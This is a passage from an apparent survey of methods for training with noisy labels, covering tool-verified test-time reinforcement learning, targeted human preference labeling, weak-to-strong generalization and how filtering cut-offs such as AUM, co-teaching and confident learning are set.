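Training the correction network and choosing the weights took just over 1% of the training time on CIFAR. Getting checked labels is the main burden, but the benefit of adding more falls quickly. On Clothing1M, a large set of shop photographs with natural label errors, a tenth of the available clean data provided about four fifths of the gain from using all of it. Accuracy was 69.21% with ordinary training, 78.17% with a tenth of the clean data and 80.23% with all of it.

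### Tools that check the answers being voted on

For some tasks, a program can provide the outside evidence. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) adds such a check to TTRL. The model still answers each question 64 times. A second language model, the verifier, reads each solution and writes a short Python program that recomputes the answer from the problem statement. An answer that matches its program's result counts as five votes, and any other answer counts as one. The answer with the most votes becomes the pseudo-label, and training proceeds as before.

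The most frequently used verifier, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, was right about 73% of the time, and fewer than half the answers it approved were correct. The reported figures imply that it approved about half of the right answers and a fifth of the wrong ones. Even a verifier this inaccurate can change the result of a vote. If an approved answer counts as five votes and any other answer as one, a right answer counts as three votes on average and a wrong one as 1.8. In the example with two possible answers, 40 right answers in 100 would receive 120 votes and the 60 wrong ones 108. The right answer now needs just over 37.5% of the original votes to win, instead of just over half. With 30 right answers in 100, it would still lose, by 90 votes to 126.

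These are averages, and the verifier may do much worse on particular questions. If the verifier misreads a problem in the same way as the solution, the program confirms the mistake. That may be why counting only the approved answers did worse than giving them extra weight, although the average rates suggest it should do better.

Liao and colleagues compared the method with TTRL on three sets of mathematics problems, using five small language models, and it scored higher in all 15 comparisons. The largest relative gain was on AIME 2024, where Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B improved from 15.8% to 20.8%. That gain amounts to only one and a half problems out of 30, and many of the other gains were smaller than the variation between runs, so the consistent improvement is stronger evidence than any single result.

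Logic puzzles provided a clearer test. In each puzzle, two characters make statements, and the solver must work out which of them always lies. The verifier translated each proposed solution into logical constraints, and the program Z3 checked whether they could all be true. Training with majority voting (TTRL) slightly lowered accuracy on new puzzles, from 52.1% to 48.6%. Training with the Z3 check raised it to 78.5%, which shows that the model could learn the task well from reliable feedback.

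Some of the benefit on mathematics might have come from the second model's knowledge rather than from running the programs. Liao and colleagues tested this by having each model write its own checking programs. On AIME 2024, this kept nearly all of the gain for two of three models, but only 0.9 of the 5 points for Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B. That model reached 18.3%, about halfway between TTRL and the full method, when the second model judged solutions without running any code.

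With 64 answers per question, checking made the models process 61% more tokens (pieces of text). But with only 16 answers per question, the method reached 20.0% on AIME 2024 while using 60% fewer tokens than TTRL, which reached 15.8%.

### Human labels where the model disagrees

When no program can check a label, people have to, and a model can help choose which labels they check. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) applied this to preference data, which developers use to train language models to respond as people would like. Each example contains two responses to the same prompt and a label recording which is better.

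In their method, GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, first labels the better response in every pair. A reward model trained on these labels then scores each response. For most pairs, the response labeled better also gets the higher score. The pairs where that response scores only slightly higher, or scores lower, are the most likely to be mislabeled, so people check some of these. The next reward model trains on the checked labels, each repeated four times, and on the labels that the previous model's scores supported by the widest margins. The process then repeats.

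Xu and colleagues tested targeted human labeling on two public datasets: HH-RLHF, with 161,000 pairs of chatbot responses, and TL;DR, with 93,000 pairs of summaries. On HH-RLHF, human labels for a targeted 6% of the pairs (about 9,700) raised the reward model's accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%. On TL;DR, labels for 7% of the pairs (about 6,500) raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. Compared with labeling the same number of randomly chosen pairs, targeting made the gain per human label 15.9 times larger on HH-RLHF and 5.3 times larger on TL;DR.

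They also ran the process without people, starting from the labels of a smaller model, GPT-4o mini. The reward model still filtered the labels in each round, but no new information came in.

| | HH-RLHF, start | HH-RLHF, after five rounds | TL;DR, start | TL;DR, after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human labels | 75.0 | 75.7 | 74.7 | 75.2 |
| Human labels for 1% of all pairs per round | 75.0 | 87.7 | 74.7 | 83.7 |

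This comparison is some of the best evidence for using information from outside the model, because the two runs differed mainly in the human labels. The reward model's predictions identified suspect labels, but acting on those predictions alone did not improve the model much.

One complication is that Xu and colleagues used a model to decide which labels were correct. Earlier work had found many mistakes in the human labels of both datasets, so they trained a reward model on all of the human labels and reversed every label it disagreed with. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. They then used the reversed labels as the human judgments in all their experiments.

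To test this step, they trained one language model on the original labels and another on the partly reversed ones, then had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare each one's responses with those of the model both started from. On HH-RLHF, the model trained on the original labels won 51.0% of the comparisons, and the one trained on the partly reversed labels won 55.7%. On TL;DR, the figures were 59.4% and 60.2%. These comparisons by a separate model suggest that reversing the labels corrected more mistakes than it introduced.

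This result favors internal checks, since a model improved human labels using only patterns in those labels. It also makes the main results look better than they would with real annotators. Any label that a reward model rated as unlikely had already been changed, so the labels were unusually easy for a reward model to learn. The comparison with and without human labels still holds, but accuracy may not reach nearly 90% when people supply the answers directly.

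If GPT-4o makes a consistent mistake, targeting can miss it. The reward model learns the mistake and gives those pairs a large margin in favor of the wrong label, so they look like the most reliable examples in the dataset and nobody checks them. Xu and colleagues guard against this by showing people a sample of high-margin pairs, less than 0.1% of the data, and revising the labeling model's instructions if people often disagree with the labels.

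### When a stronger model should overrule its supervisor

Sometimes the only available supervisor is less capable than the model. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using small language models to stand in for human supervisors. A small model learned a task from true labels and then labeled new examples. A larger model trained on those labels and often became more accurate than its supervisor.

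The measure of success was the performance gap recovered. This is the share of the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and the larger model's accuracy with true labels that the larger model closes when trained on the supervisor's labels. If the supervisor is 70% accurate, and the larger model reaches 90% with true labels and 80% with the supervisor's labels, it has recovered 50% of the gap.

The supervisor's labels are outside evidence, since the larger model did not produce them, but many are wrong. A model that copies them all will repeat the supervisor's mistakes, and one that ignores them learns nothing from them. Burns and colleagues proposed a compromise, the confidence loss, which trains the larger model toward a blend:

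target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × larger model's own prediction, rounded to 0 or 1

They usually set α to 0.5. Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 0.3 probability of being true and the larger model gives it 0.8. The larger model's prediction rounds to 1, so the target is 0.65, and a statement the supervisor rated as probably false is now labeled as probably true. This is label correction with a fixed weight, as in bootstrapping, except that rounding treats the model's prediction as certain.

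*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) later tested the confidence loss on questions about science (SciQ), short passages (BoolQ) and everyday situations (CosmosQA). Either GPT-2 or Qwen-1.8B supervised the larger model, Qwen-14B. The table gives the performance gap recovered, in percent.

| | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's labels only | 45.99 | 3.92 | 21.37 |
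| With confidence loss | 60.98 | −10.76 | 27.49 |
| With selective method | 64.81 | 14.92 | 35.21 |
| Qwen-1.8B's labels only | 44.79 | 17.56 | 21.15 |
| With confidence loss | 59.38 | 32.85 | 20.87 |
| With selective method | 70.83 | 40.67 | 44.57 |

The confidence loss helped in four of the six cases. On BoolQ with GPT-2, the larger model trained with it was less accurate than its supervisor, at 62.22% compared with 64.91%. The loss gives the larger model's predictions the same influence on every question, regardless of how reliable they are.

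The selective method of Lang and colleagues replaces the supervisor's label with the larger model's own answer only on questions the model can probably answer correctly. They train the model to predict whether its answer to a question is right, using a separate dataset with true labels. If the predicted probability is above 0.8, the model's answer becomes the training label. Otherwise, they keep the supervisor's label, with a small adjustment toward the labels of similar questions.

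The method therefore needs checked labels, which can come from a different task. Here they came from ARC, a set of school science questions. Some of the gain came from training on those extra labels. With Qwen-1.8B as supervisor, Lang and colleagues also trained the model to predict what it knew without using the predictions to choose labels. This provided about two thirds to three quarters of the accuracy gain on SciQ and BoolQ, and just over a third on CosmosQA.

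A more serious problem is that a classifier trained to predict which questions the model could answer did not transfer well to harder tasks. Lang and colleagues measured how often it gave a higher score to a question the model could answer than to one the model could not, where guessing would give 50%. After training on ARC, the classifier reached 89% on SciQ and about 80% on BoolQ and CosmosQA, but only 64% on Winogrande, a set of difficult language puzzles, and 48% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Training on GSM8K's own true labels raised the GSM8K figure to 69%, so the checked labels have to resemble the task.

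Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, instead use the supervisor's uncertainty to choose which labels to train on. The supervisor answers each question ten times, and if its most common answer appears often enough, the larger model trains on that answer. The larger model then answers the questions the supervisor was unsure about, also ten times each. They add its consistent answers to the training set and retrain on the combined set, starting from the original larger model.

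The second round is needed because the first removes the harder questions. On MATH, a set of competition problems rated from 1 to 5 for difficulty, raising the consistency threshold lowered the average difficulty of the remaining problems from 3.48 to 2.66.

When Llama 3 8B Instruct supervised Llama 3 70B on GSM8K, the larger model's accuracy was 75.20% with all the supervisor's labels, 80.28% after the first round and 81.50% after the second. These scores recovered 7%, 99% and 121% of the performance gap. The 121% is less impressive than it sounds, since the whole gap was only about 5.6 points and the larger model finished about one point above its score with true labels. The second-round gain required filtering the larger model's answers. When Shi and colleagues added all of them in that round, accuracy fell from 80.07% to 78.84% at a threshold of 60%, while adding only the consistent ones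 raised it to 81.50%.

This method doesn't train on checked labels, but setting its thresholds requires them. Shi and colleagues found the best thresholds by experiment, and these varied considerably between tasks. In an additional round with another pair of models, the best threshold was 100% on GSM8K and 30% on MATH.

Both rounds also rely on consistency, so the bounds of Wang and colleagues apply. If the supervisor gives the same wrong answer ten times out of ten, the label enters the training set in the first round, and the larger model cannot reject it. The selective method would let the larger model reject that label if it could answer correctly, but it also risks accepting the larger model's own confident mistakes.

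### Scarce and fallible checks

Defenders of internal checks can reply that outside evidence is hardest to obtain where it matters most. A program can check a sum or a logic puzzle, but not whether a dark photograph shows a cat. People can label photographs, but Burns and colleagues were motivated by the concern that people will be unable to judge the work of models more capable than they are. And after training on ARC's science questions, Lang and colleagues' classifier did no better than chance at predicting which mathematics problems the larger model could solve.

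Outside checks can also repeat the errors they are supposed to catch. Liao and colleagues tested a verifier with 0.5 billion parameters on a model of the same size. Average accuracy over the three mathematics benchmarks was 14.3%, compared with 15.7% for TTRL without a verifier. The verifier often copied the proposed answer into a program that only printed it, so the program's output matched the answer even when the answer was wrong.

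A clean set has the same problem if its labels come from the same kind of annotators as the rest. In the study by Wei and colleagues, a majority vote of three crowd workers was wrong for 9% of CIFAR-10 pictures. A supposedly clean set of 5,000 pictures labeled this way would contain about 450 errors. If the workers labeled most of its dark cats "dog", closed-loop correction would learn to keep that wrong label.

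These objections limit what outside evidence can do, but a model's own agreement is still not a good substitute. Approval of a label multiplies the odds that it is right by a/b, where a is the chance of approving a right label and b is the chance of approving a wrong one. The 1.5-billion-parameter verifier approved about half of the right answers and a fifth of the wrong ones, so its approval multiplies the odds by roughly 2.5. A network that has learned to classify dark cats as dogs approves nearly every wrong label on those pictures and few of the right ones, so its approval lowers the odds, however confident it is.

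Finding an error also takes fewer independently checked labels than correcting it. Suppose that 1% of the labels a model is most confident in are wrong in the same way. A random check of 300 of them would find about three errors on average, with a 95% chance of finding at least one. This works only if the person choosing the sample ignores the model's confidence, since checks aimed at low-confidence labels would miss these errors. The annotator must also be able to label difficult examples correctly, such as a cat in a dark photograph.

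## How filtering thresholds are set, and what a stricter one costs

With a few hundred checked labels, you can set a filter's cut-off by trying several values and keeping the one that works best. Most filters are used without checked labels, so their designers need another rule for how doubtful a label can look before the filter drops it. Mislabeled pictures usually get poor scores, but so do unusual pictures with the right label, and a cut-off can separate the two only where their scores differ.

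Suppose 300 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and a filter can use either a loose or a strict cut-off:

| | Right labels kept | Wrong labels kept | Purity | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 700 | 300 | 70.0% | 100% |
| Loose cut-off | 650 | 60 | 91.5% | 92.9% |
| Strict cut-off | 400 | 12 | 97.1% | 57.1% |
| Strict cut-off, 40 wrong labels memorized | 400 | 40 | 90.9% | 57.1% |

The strict cut-off removes 48 more wrong labels than the loose one, but also 250 more right ones. That may be worthwhile if the pictures stay in training without their labels, as in SELF and DivideMix, but the loss is greater if they are thrown away.

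The last row shows what happens if the network has already memorized 40 of the 60 wrong labels that the loose cut-off keeps, and predicts them with near-full confidence. The strict cut-off keeps at least those 40, so its purity is at most 90.9%, slightly worse than the loose one's. Of the 270 labels that only the loose cut-off keeps, 250 (92.6%) are right, so the strict cut-off discards a purer group than it keeps.

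### Agreement with the top prediction

SELF keeps a label y if it is the class with the highest averaged probability z̄:

keep y if y = argmax z̄

The rule implies a cut-off that varies from picture to picture, though nobody has to choose it. With ten classes, a label with a probability of 0.15 passes if every other class has a lower probability, while a label with 0.48 fails if another class has 0.52.

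The rule also depends on each picture having one right answer. Nguyen and colleagues relaxed it on ImageNet to keep any label among the network's top five classes, because photographs there may show several objects. If a picture of a dog on a sofa is labeled "sofa" and the network predicts "dog", the stricter rule drops a right label, and they expected this to make recall low. The looser rule lets through few additional wrong labels when errors are random. With 1,000 classes, if the true class is in the top five, a random wrong label matches one of the other four about once in 250 times. But the looser rule misses many errors between similar classes, because the name of a similar dog breed will often be among the top five.

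In *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy*, Das, Dhillon and colleagues (2025) measured how the agreement rule's results change as noise increases. The wrong labels came from a privacy technique that randomly changes some labels before training, so that nobody can be sure of any one person's true label. They trained a network on the changed labels, kept the labels that matched its predictions, and trained a new network on those. The table shows the results in percent, with the last column calculated from the others.

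| | Given labels that are right | Labels kept | Purity | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, light noise | 76.7 | 76 | 95.9 | 95 |
| CIFAR-10, medium | 57.1 | 55 | 92.7 | 89 |
| CIFAR-10, heavy | 32.6 | 31 | 76.2 | 72 |
| CIFAR-100, light noise | 68.1 | 56 | 94.8 | 78 |
| CIFAR-100, medium | 46.3 | 34 | 91.6 | 67 |
| CIFAR-100, heavy | 22.4 | 11 | 76.1 | 37 |

The rule kept fewer labels as the noise grew, without anyone adjusting it. Under the heaviest noise on CIFAR-100, it discarded almost two thirds of the correct labels, and a quarter of the labels it kept were wrong. The new network was still more accurate than the original one.

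Das and colleagues also compared agreement directly with confidence. Their confidence rule ignored the given labels. It took the half of the pictures with the widest gap between the two most probable classes, and trained a new network on the predictions for those. Test accuracy under the heaviest noise, in percent, was as follows:

| | Original network | Retrained on confident predictions | Retrained on matching labels |
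|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57.78 | 62.09 | 63.84 |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.53 | 24.99 | 29.98 |

Agreement did better both times, probably because it uses both the prediction and the given label as evidence, while confidence uses only the prediction. The comparison isn't quite even, though, because the confidence rule always kept half the pictures. On CIFAR-100, the network was right about only 24.9% of its training pictures, so even a perfect ranking would have left about half of the chosen predictions wrong. A stricter confidence cut-off might have narrowed the gap. Since a random process produced the wrong labels, the experiment doesn't show which rule works better on labels that people got wrong.

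### A fixed share, or a curve fitted to the losses

Co-teaching ranks the labels in each batch by their loss and keeps a share R of them, which depends on the epoch T:

R(T) = 1 − η × min(T/Tₖ, 1)

Here η is the noise rate and Tₖ is the epoch, usually the tenth, when the share of examples kept stops falling. At 40% noise, the filter keeps 80% of each batch in epoch 5 and 60% from epoch 10 on.

A mistake in the noise rate η makes the filter drop the wrong share of labels. If η is set to 40% when the true rate is 30%, the filter drops 40 of every 100 labels, including at least ten correct ones. Sun and colleagues point out that the share can be wrong even when η is right, because the noise rate varies between batches. With 40% noise overall, about one batch of 100 in sixteen contains 48 or more wrong labels by chance. The filter keeps 60 labels from such a batch, but at most 52 are correct,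 so at least eight wrong ones get through however good the ranking is.

DivideMix looks at the whole dataset instead. Its two bell curves give the probability w that a label with loss ℓ belongs to the low-loss group:

w = π₁N₁(ℓ) / (π₁N₁(ℓ) + π₂N₂(ℓ))

N₁ and N₂ are the heights of the low-loss and high-loss curves at ℓ, and π₁ and π₂ are the shares of labels in the two groups. Suppose the curves have means of 0.5 and 2.5 and both have a standard deviation of 0.6. If the groups are equally large, w is 0.16 for a label with a loss of 1.8, and a cut-off of 0.5 removes it. If the low-loss group contains 90% of the labels, w is 0.63 for the same loss, and the label stays. The fit therefore adjusts to the noise rate without needing it as an input.

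A two-part mixture method needs two groups that roughly match its assumed curves, and it will produce two groups whether or not they correspond to right and wrong labels. *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested one such method, DY-Bootstrap, on the original CIFAR-10, where nearly all labels are right. The method marked 15.5% of the labels as wrong, and its test error was 10.0%, compared with 8.1% for ordinary training. Some of the increase in error may have come from another part of the method, which blends the labels with the network's predictions.

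### Confidence levels, fixed and adaptive

In semi-supervised learning, the cut-off determines which pseudo-labels a model trains on. FixMatch, a widely used method from 2020, has the model predict a class for a lightly altered version of an unlabeled picture. If the predicted class has a probability above 0.95, it becomes the target for a heavily altered version of the same picture. Otherwise, FixMatch leaves the picture out of that step.

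A fixed threshold works only if a confidence of 0.95 means roughly the same thing for every class and at every stage of training. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Tuning for Data-Efficient Deep Learning*, tested FixMatch on photographs of birds, always with labels for 15% of the pictures. As the number of species rose from 10 to 200, the pseudo-labels became much less accurate and test accuracy fell too, despite the high threshold. Their own method has no threshold. It compares each picture with a group of others that share its pseudo-label, and the ones that really resemble it have the most influence.

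Improving a network's calibration can help people decide where to put the cut-off. A network is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 95% of its predictions with a confidence of 0.95 are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues showed in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that modern networks tend to be overconfident, and that dividing their raw scores by one well-chosen number corrects most of it. With two classes, however, this correction leaves the order of the examples unchanged, so it can't move a wrong label below a right one. It also needs held-out data with right labels. If 60% of the dark cats in the held-out set are labeled "dog", a network that gives each of them a probability of 0.6 for "dog" is perfectly calibrated to those labels.

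FlexMatch (2021) lowers the level for classes that the network seems to have learned less well. In its basic form,

level for class c = 0.95 × n(c) / max n

where n(c) is the number of unlabeled pictures that the network assigns to c with a confidence above 0.95, and max n is the largest such number for any class. If there are 1,000 confident trucks and 400 confident cats, and no class has more than 1,000, the level for "cat" is 0.38. FreeMatch (2022) replaces the 0.95 as well. Its general level τ starts at 1 divided by the number of classes and follows a moving average of the network's confidence, and then

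level for class c = τ × p̄(c) / max p̄

where p̄(c) is a moving average of the probability that the network gives to class c.

Both rules let in more examples of difficult classes, which raises recall where the network's predictions are least reliable. They also can't distinguish difficult classes from merely rare ones, since both will have low counts.

Wen and colleagues note that FlexMatch learns quickly, reaching about 94% of its final accuracy in a fifth of the training. But in their experiment with two crescents, which also used FlexMatch, early mistakes mostly persisted. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy fell steeply when it had fewer than a certain number of labeled pictures. Adapting the threshold to the network's confidence doesn't help much if that confidence is misplaced from the start.

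### Class averages and selection in one pass

Confident learning, which Curtis Northcutt, Lu Jiang and Isaac Chuang introduced in 2019, derives a level for each class from the given labels:

t(j) = average predicted probability of class j over all examples labeled j

The predictions for each example have to come from a network that did not train on it. The method considers the classes whose probability reaches their own threshold and picks the most probable. If that class differs from the given label, the label is suspect.

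Suppose the network's average confidence is 0.9 for trucks and 0.6 for cats. A picture labeled "truck" is then suspect if the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.65, which is above the cat average, but a picture labeled "cat" is not suspect if "truck" gets 0.65, which is below the truck average. A single threshold for both classes would flag both pictures or neither. Like CANOLA, the method assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the class.

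Sun and colleagues use class averages in Jo-SNC, together with a way to select from the whole dataset without an extra pass through it. DivideMix has to run its networks over every training picture before each epoch, which is expensive for large datasets. Co-teaching avoids this, but only by comparing labels within a batch. A loss has no upper limit, which makes it awkward to compare with a fixed level, so Jo-SNC uses a bounded score:

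score = 1 − JS(p, y)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the prediction p and the label y are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Leaving aside a smoothing of the labels that the method also applies, a probability of 0.9 for the given label produces a score of 0.95, a probability of 0.5 a score of 0.69, and a probability of 0.1 a score of 0.24. Jo-SNC records these scores as the pictures pass through the network in ordinary training. At the end of the epoch it averages them for each class and updates the level for the next one:

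new level = ω × old level + (1 − ω) × class average

The filter can then apply a threshold based on the whole dataset to each batch, even though each picture is processed only once per epoch. The threshold is approximate because the network changes during the epoch and the threshold lags behind it.

Sun and colleagues compared four ways of setting the level within Jo-SNC, using the version of CIFAR-100 that also contains pictures belonging to none of the classes. Test accuracy, in percent, was as follows:

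| | 50% symmetric noise | 40% asymmetric noise |
|---|---|---|
| Preset schedule | 59.91 | 57.74 |
| Two-part mixture | 60.64 | 59.81 |
| One average for all classes | 60.92 | 60.12 |
| An average for each class | 62.70 | 63.06 |

Giving each class its own threshold added 1.8 and 2.9 points, more than the difference between the mixture and the single average. Sun and colleagues concede that careful tuning could make the preset schedule competitive, but the right values would differ between datasets.

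When the cut-off is an average, some labels always score below it, so the rule tends to drop correct labels even from a class with no errors. Jo-SNC reduces this problem because its cut-offs start at zero and rise gradually, and because its neighbor rule can keep a label that scores below the cut-off.

### Mislabeling examples on purpose

Pleiss and colleagues deliberately mislabeled some pictures and used those pictures' scores to see how wrong labels score in that dataset.

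Their score is based on logits, the raw numbers that a network converts into probabilities. In each epoch t, the margin M is the logit of the given label minus the highest logit of any other class. If a bird is labeled "dog" and the logits are 2 for "dog" and 5 for "bird", the margin is −3. The area under the margin (AUM) is the average over T epochs:

AUM = (M₁ + M₂ + … + M_T) / T

Margins fluctuate so much during training that those of a right and a wrong label can cross several times. Averaging smooths out these fluctuations, which is also why SELF averages its predictions, and the averaged margins separate after the first few epochs.

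The obvious cut-off would be zero, which resembles the agreement rule, since a negative margin means that the network prefers another class. On CIFAR-10 with 40% noise, that would have worked fairly well, because most labels with a negative AUM were wrong. On CIFAR-100, up to 40% of the right labels also had a negative AUM. Pleiss and colleagues therefore set the cut-off as follows:

1. In a training set with N examples and c classes, choose N/(c + 1) examples at random and give them the label of a new class that doesn't exist. For 45,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, that is about 4,090.
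2. Train the network until the first drop in the learning rate, and record the AUM of every example.
3. Find the AUM that 99% of the fake-class examples fall below. Treat every other label with an AUM at or below this value as wrong.
4. Repeat with a different set of fake-class examples, to judge the labels that were replaced the first time.

The fake class matters because it is wrong for every picture. Some labels are already wrong, so giving a mislabeled picture of a bird a random existing label might correct it by accident.

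When Pleiss and colleagues removed CIFAR-100 examples in order of AUM and retrained, the test error was lowest near the cut-off set using the fake class. Using the 90th percentile instead of the 99th changed the error by only 4% in relative terms. On CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, removing the flagged examples cut the test error from 43.3% to 12.5%, not far above the 9.7% from training on only the correctly labelled examples. At 80% noise the gap was much larger, with 45.6% error after removal and 12.6% with correct labels only.

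### Hard examples and rare classes

A low score is weak evidence of a wrong label when the image itself is difficult. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) gives an example from a set of scans in which 20% of the labels had been flipped. The paper estimated which training examples contributed most to the misclassification of one scan. Only three of the top ten had flipped labels, and the ten also included scans with odd patterns or artifacts. The paper regards three out of ten as more than chance, but with 20% of labels flipped, a random ten would include at least three flipped labels about a third of the time.

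Preference data for language models may have the same problem. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) sorted pairs of responses by difficulty and found that training on the hardest ones made the model worse. Flipping the labels of the hardest 40% did not help, so the paper concludes that wrong labels weren't the main cause. This is a rough test, because flipping every label in that group would add more errors than it removed unless more than half were wrong.

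Filters that select by loss therefore favor easy examples, as Liu and colleagues also point out. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (Pan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes considering the direction of change as well as the level. It treats a label as possibly right if the label's probability tends to gain on that of every other class. Suppose a dark cat has the right label, and its probability for "cat" goes from 0.10 to 0.20 to 0.30 while "dog" falls from 0.60 to 0.50 to 0.45. The loss is still high and the agreement rule would drop the label, but the lead of "dog" over "cat" has shrunk from 0.50 to 0.15. Memorization also raises the probability of a wrong label, so this evidence is useful only before memorization gets going.

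*Self-Filtering* (2022) instead filters examples by how their predictions fluctuate. It stores each example's past predictions and drops examples whose predictions matched the label earlier but no longer do. A difficult picture near the boundary between two classes can stay in training despite its high loss, as long as its prediction has not switched away from its label.

Losing hard examples does not always hurt. When Pleiss and colleagues removed 13% of the original CIFAR-100, the test error fell from 33.0% to 31.8%. With 20% added label noise, their filter gave an error of 34.5%, compared with 35.5% for training on all the correctly labeled examples and only those. They think this is because the filter also removed ambiguous pictures. But a filter can remove too much. INCV, the cross-validation filter from the 2019 study by Chen, Liao and colleagues, flagged 27.4% of the original CIFAR-100,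 and the error rose to 38.2%.

Overall accuracy can also hide how unevenly a stricter cut-off removes right labels. Suppose 50 of the 700 right labels in the earlier example belong to an unusual kind of picture, and the loose cut-off keeps 30 of them while the strict one keeps five. Moving from the loose cut-off to the strict one lowers recall from 92.9% to 57.1% for the whole dataset, but from 60% to 10% for the unusual pictures. The network then has hardly any labels to learn about them from, so it will probably score them even lower in the next round.

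Zhaowei Zhu, Tianyi Luo and Yang Liu described a similar pattern for semi-supervised learning in *The Rich Get Richer* (2021). Groups that a network classified well before it saw any unlabeled data gained the most from its pseudo-labels, while groups with low initial accuracy gained little and some ended up worse off. Separate thresholds for each class should reduce this, but Sun and colleagues report only average accuracy on a dataset with equally large classes, so their experiments don't show whether rare classes benefit. Per-class thresholds also can't protect an unusual group within a class, such as dark cats.

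### When to start filtering

The best cut-off depends on how long the network has trained. Starting to filter too early lowers recall because the network hasn't yet learned the harder correct labels, while starting too late lowers purity, as in the MNIST example.

Das and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost on CIFAR-100 when filtering starts late. They trained a larger network for 40 epochs, using clean validation data to help decide when to stop, and for 100 epochs without such data. In the medium-noise setting, accuracy before filtering was 37.53% after 40 epochs and 26.03% after 100. Retraining on only the matching labels raised these figures to 43.87% and 30.47%. For the overtrained network, this gain was less than half of the accuracy lost to the extra training.

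Pleiss and colleagues stop training before the first drop in the learning rate, roughly halfway through a normal run. Until then, the large steps keep the network from fitting individual wrong labels. Averaging over epochs also makes the exact stopping point less important. *LiLAW* (2025) compared several detectors on CIFAR-100 with 50% symmetric noise, measuring how often each rated a random wrong label as more suspicious than a random right one. The AUM did so 96.8% of the time after three epochs and 96.4% after ten. Data-IQ fell from 93.6% to 83.5%, although a second measure of detection improved. DataMaps was no better than chance after three epochs and reached 70% after ten, so three epochs is too early for some scores.

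*Late Stopping* (2023) argues for training longer than usual. It records when the network first predicts a given label for several epochs in a row. The network learns easy correct labels first, hard correct ones later, and most wrong ones later still, so this order can separate hard correct labels from wrong ones even when their losses look alike early on. The network must stay reasonably accurate for long enough for this to work, so the method repeatedly removes the labels that take longest to learn.

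How fast the levels should rise also depends on the noise rate. In Jo-SNC, ω controls this speed, and a higher ω makes them rise more slowly. With 20% symmetric noise, Sun and colleagues got the best accuracy with an ω of 0.995. With 50%, values of 0.975 or less worked better. They suggest that under heavy noise the levels have to rise before the network memorizes too much, while under light noise a fast rise only discards useful examples.

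### Errors that score well

Each of these rules can remove wrong labels that conflict with what the network has learned from other examples. Random errors conflict in this way until the network memorizes them, and the cut-off then determines how many correct labels on hard examples are also removed.

The AUM filter works less well when errors are more systematic. If 40% of all birds are labeled "dog" and the rest correctly, the network learns to give every bird a probability of about 0.6 for "bird" and 0.4 for "dog". A fake-class label gets a probability of only about 1/(c + 1) with c real classes, or 0.09 with ten. The wrong label "dog" therefore scores much higher than the fake-class labels, and the filter keeps it. Pleiss and colleagues found that their filter missed many wrong labels at 30% and 40% asymmetric noise, and that mixture models did about as badly. On CIFAR-10 at 40% noise,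 filtering lowered the test error only from 43.7% to 41.3%. They suggest that a different kind of fake label might help, and doubt that noise this systematic is common in practice.

A higher cut-off would have worked in the bird example because the right labels still scored higher than the wrong ones. But suppose that 70 of 100 dark cats are labeled "dog" and the other 30 are correctly labeled "cat", and the network gives every dark cat a probability of 0.7 for "dog" and 0.3 for "cat". A cut-off of 0.2 keeps all 100 labels. Raising it to 0.5 removes the 30 right labels and keeps the 70 wrong ones.

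## Whether label errors are random or shared

The 100 dark cats are an invented example. Most of the experiments described so far used errors that researchers had added at random, which are the easiest kind to filter, so some of self-filtering's good results may come from the way researchers test it. How much depends on how well it works when errors share a pattern, and on how often the errors people make share one.

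### A proof for randomly flipped labels

Das and colleagues proved that a model can become more accurate by retraining on its own predictions, in a setting simple enough to analyze. It has two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and each example x is a list of d numbers:

x = y(1 + u)μ + z

The vector μ points from the boundary toward class +1, u is a nonnegative random number, and z is random variation perpendicular to μ. The classes therefore never overlap, and γ, the length of μ, measures how far apart they are. Each of the n training labels flips with probability p, independently of the example and the other labels.

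The first model is an average of the training examples, each multiplied by its given label ŷ:

θ₀ = (ŷ₁x₁ + … + ŷₙxₙ) / n

The model puts a new example in class +1 if the example points more toward θ₀ than away from it. Das and colleagues then replace every given label with the model's prediction and recompute the average.

Each correct label adds μ to the sum and each wrong one subtracts it, so if a fraction p of the labels is wrong, only 1 − 2p of the signal remains. With 40% of the labels flipped, 100 examples provide as much signal as 20 correctly labeled ones, but still have the random variation of all 100. If the first model classifies 90 of the 100 correctly, its predictions provide as much signal as 80 correct labels.

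Confirmation bias gets in the way even here. Every example helped to form θ₀, so the prediction for it leans toward its own given label, right or wrong. This lean grows with d, while the combined signal grows with n, so the proof requires enough examples per dimension:

n/d > 4λ / (γ²(1 − 2p))

Here λ is the largest variance of z in any direction. If d is 50, λ and γ are 1, and p is 0.4, the condition requires more than 1,000 examples.

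Accuracy provably rises if p is close enough to ½ and n lies within a certain range. Ignoring γ, λ and constant factors, that range runs from d/(1 − 2p)² times its own logarithm to d²/(1 − 2p)². With much less data, the first model may be no more accurate than its training labels, so its predictions would be no better as targets. Das and colleagues think the upper limit may be a by-product of their proof.

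Retraining helps because it makes the errors shrink faster. The exponent in the first model's error contains (1 − 2p)², while the one for the retrained model contains 1 − 2p. At p = 0.45 these are 0.01 and 0.1, so retraining helps most when the noise is heavy. Das and colleagues don't give a number for how close p has to be to ½.

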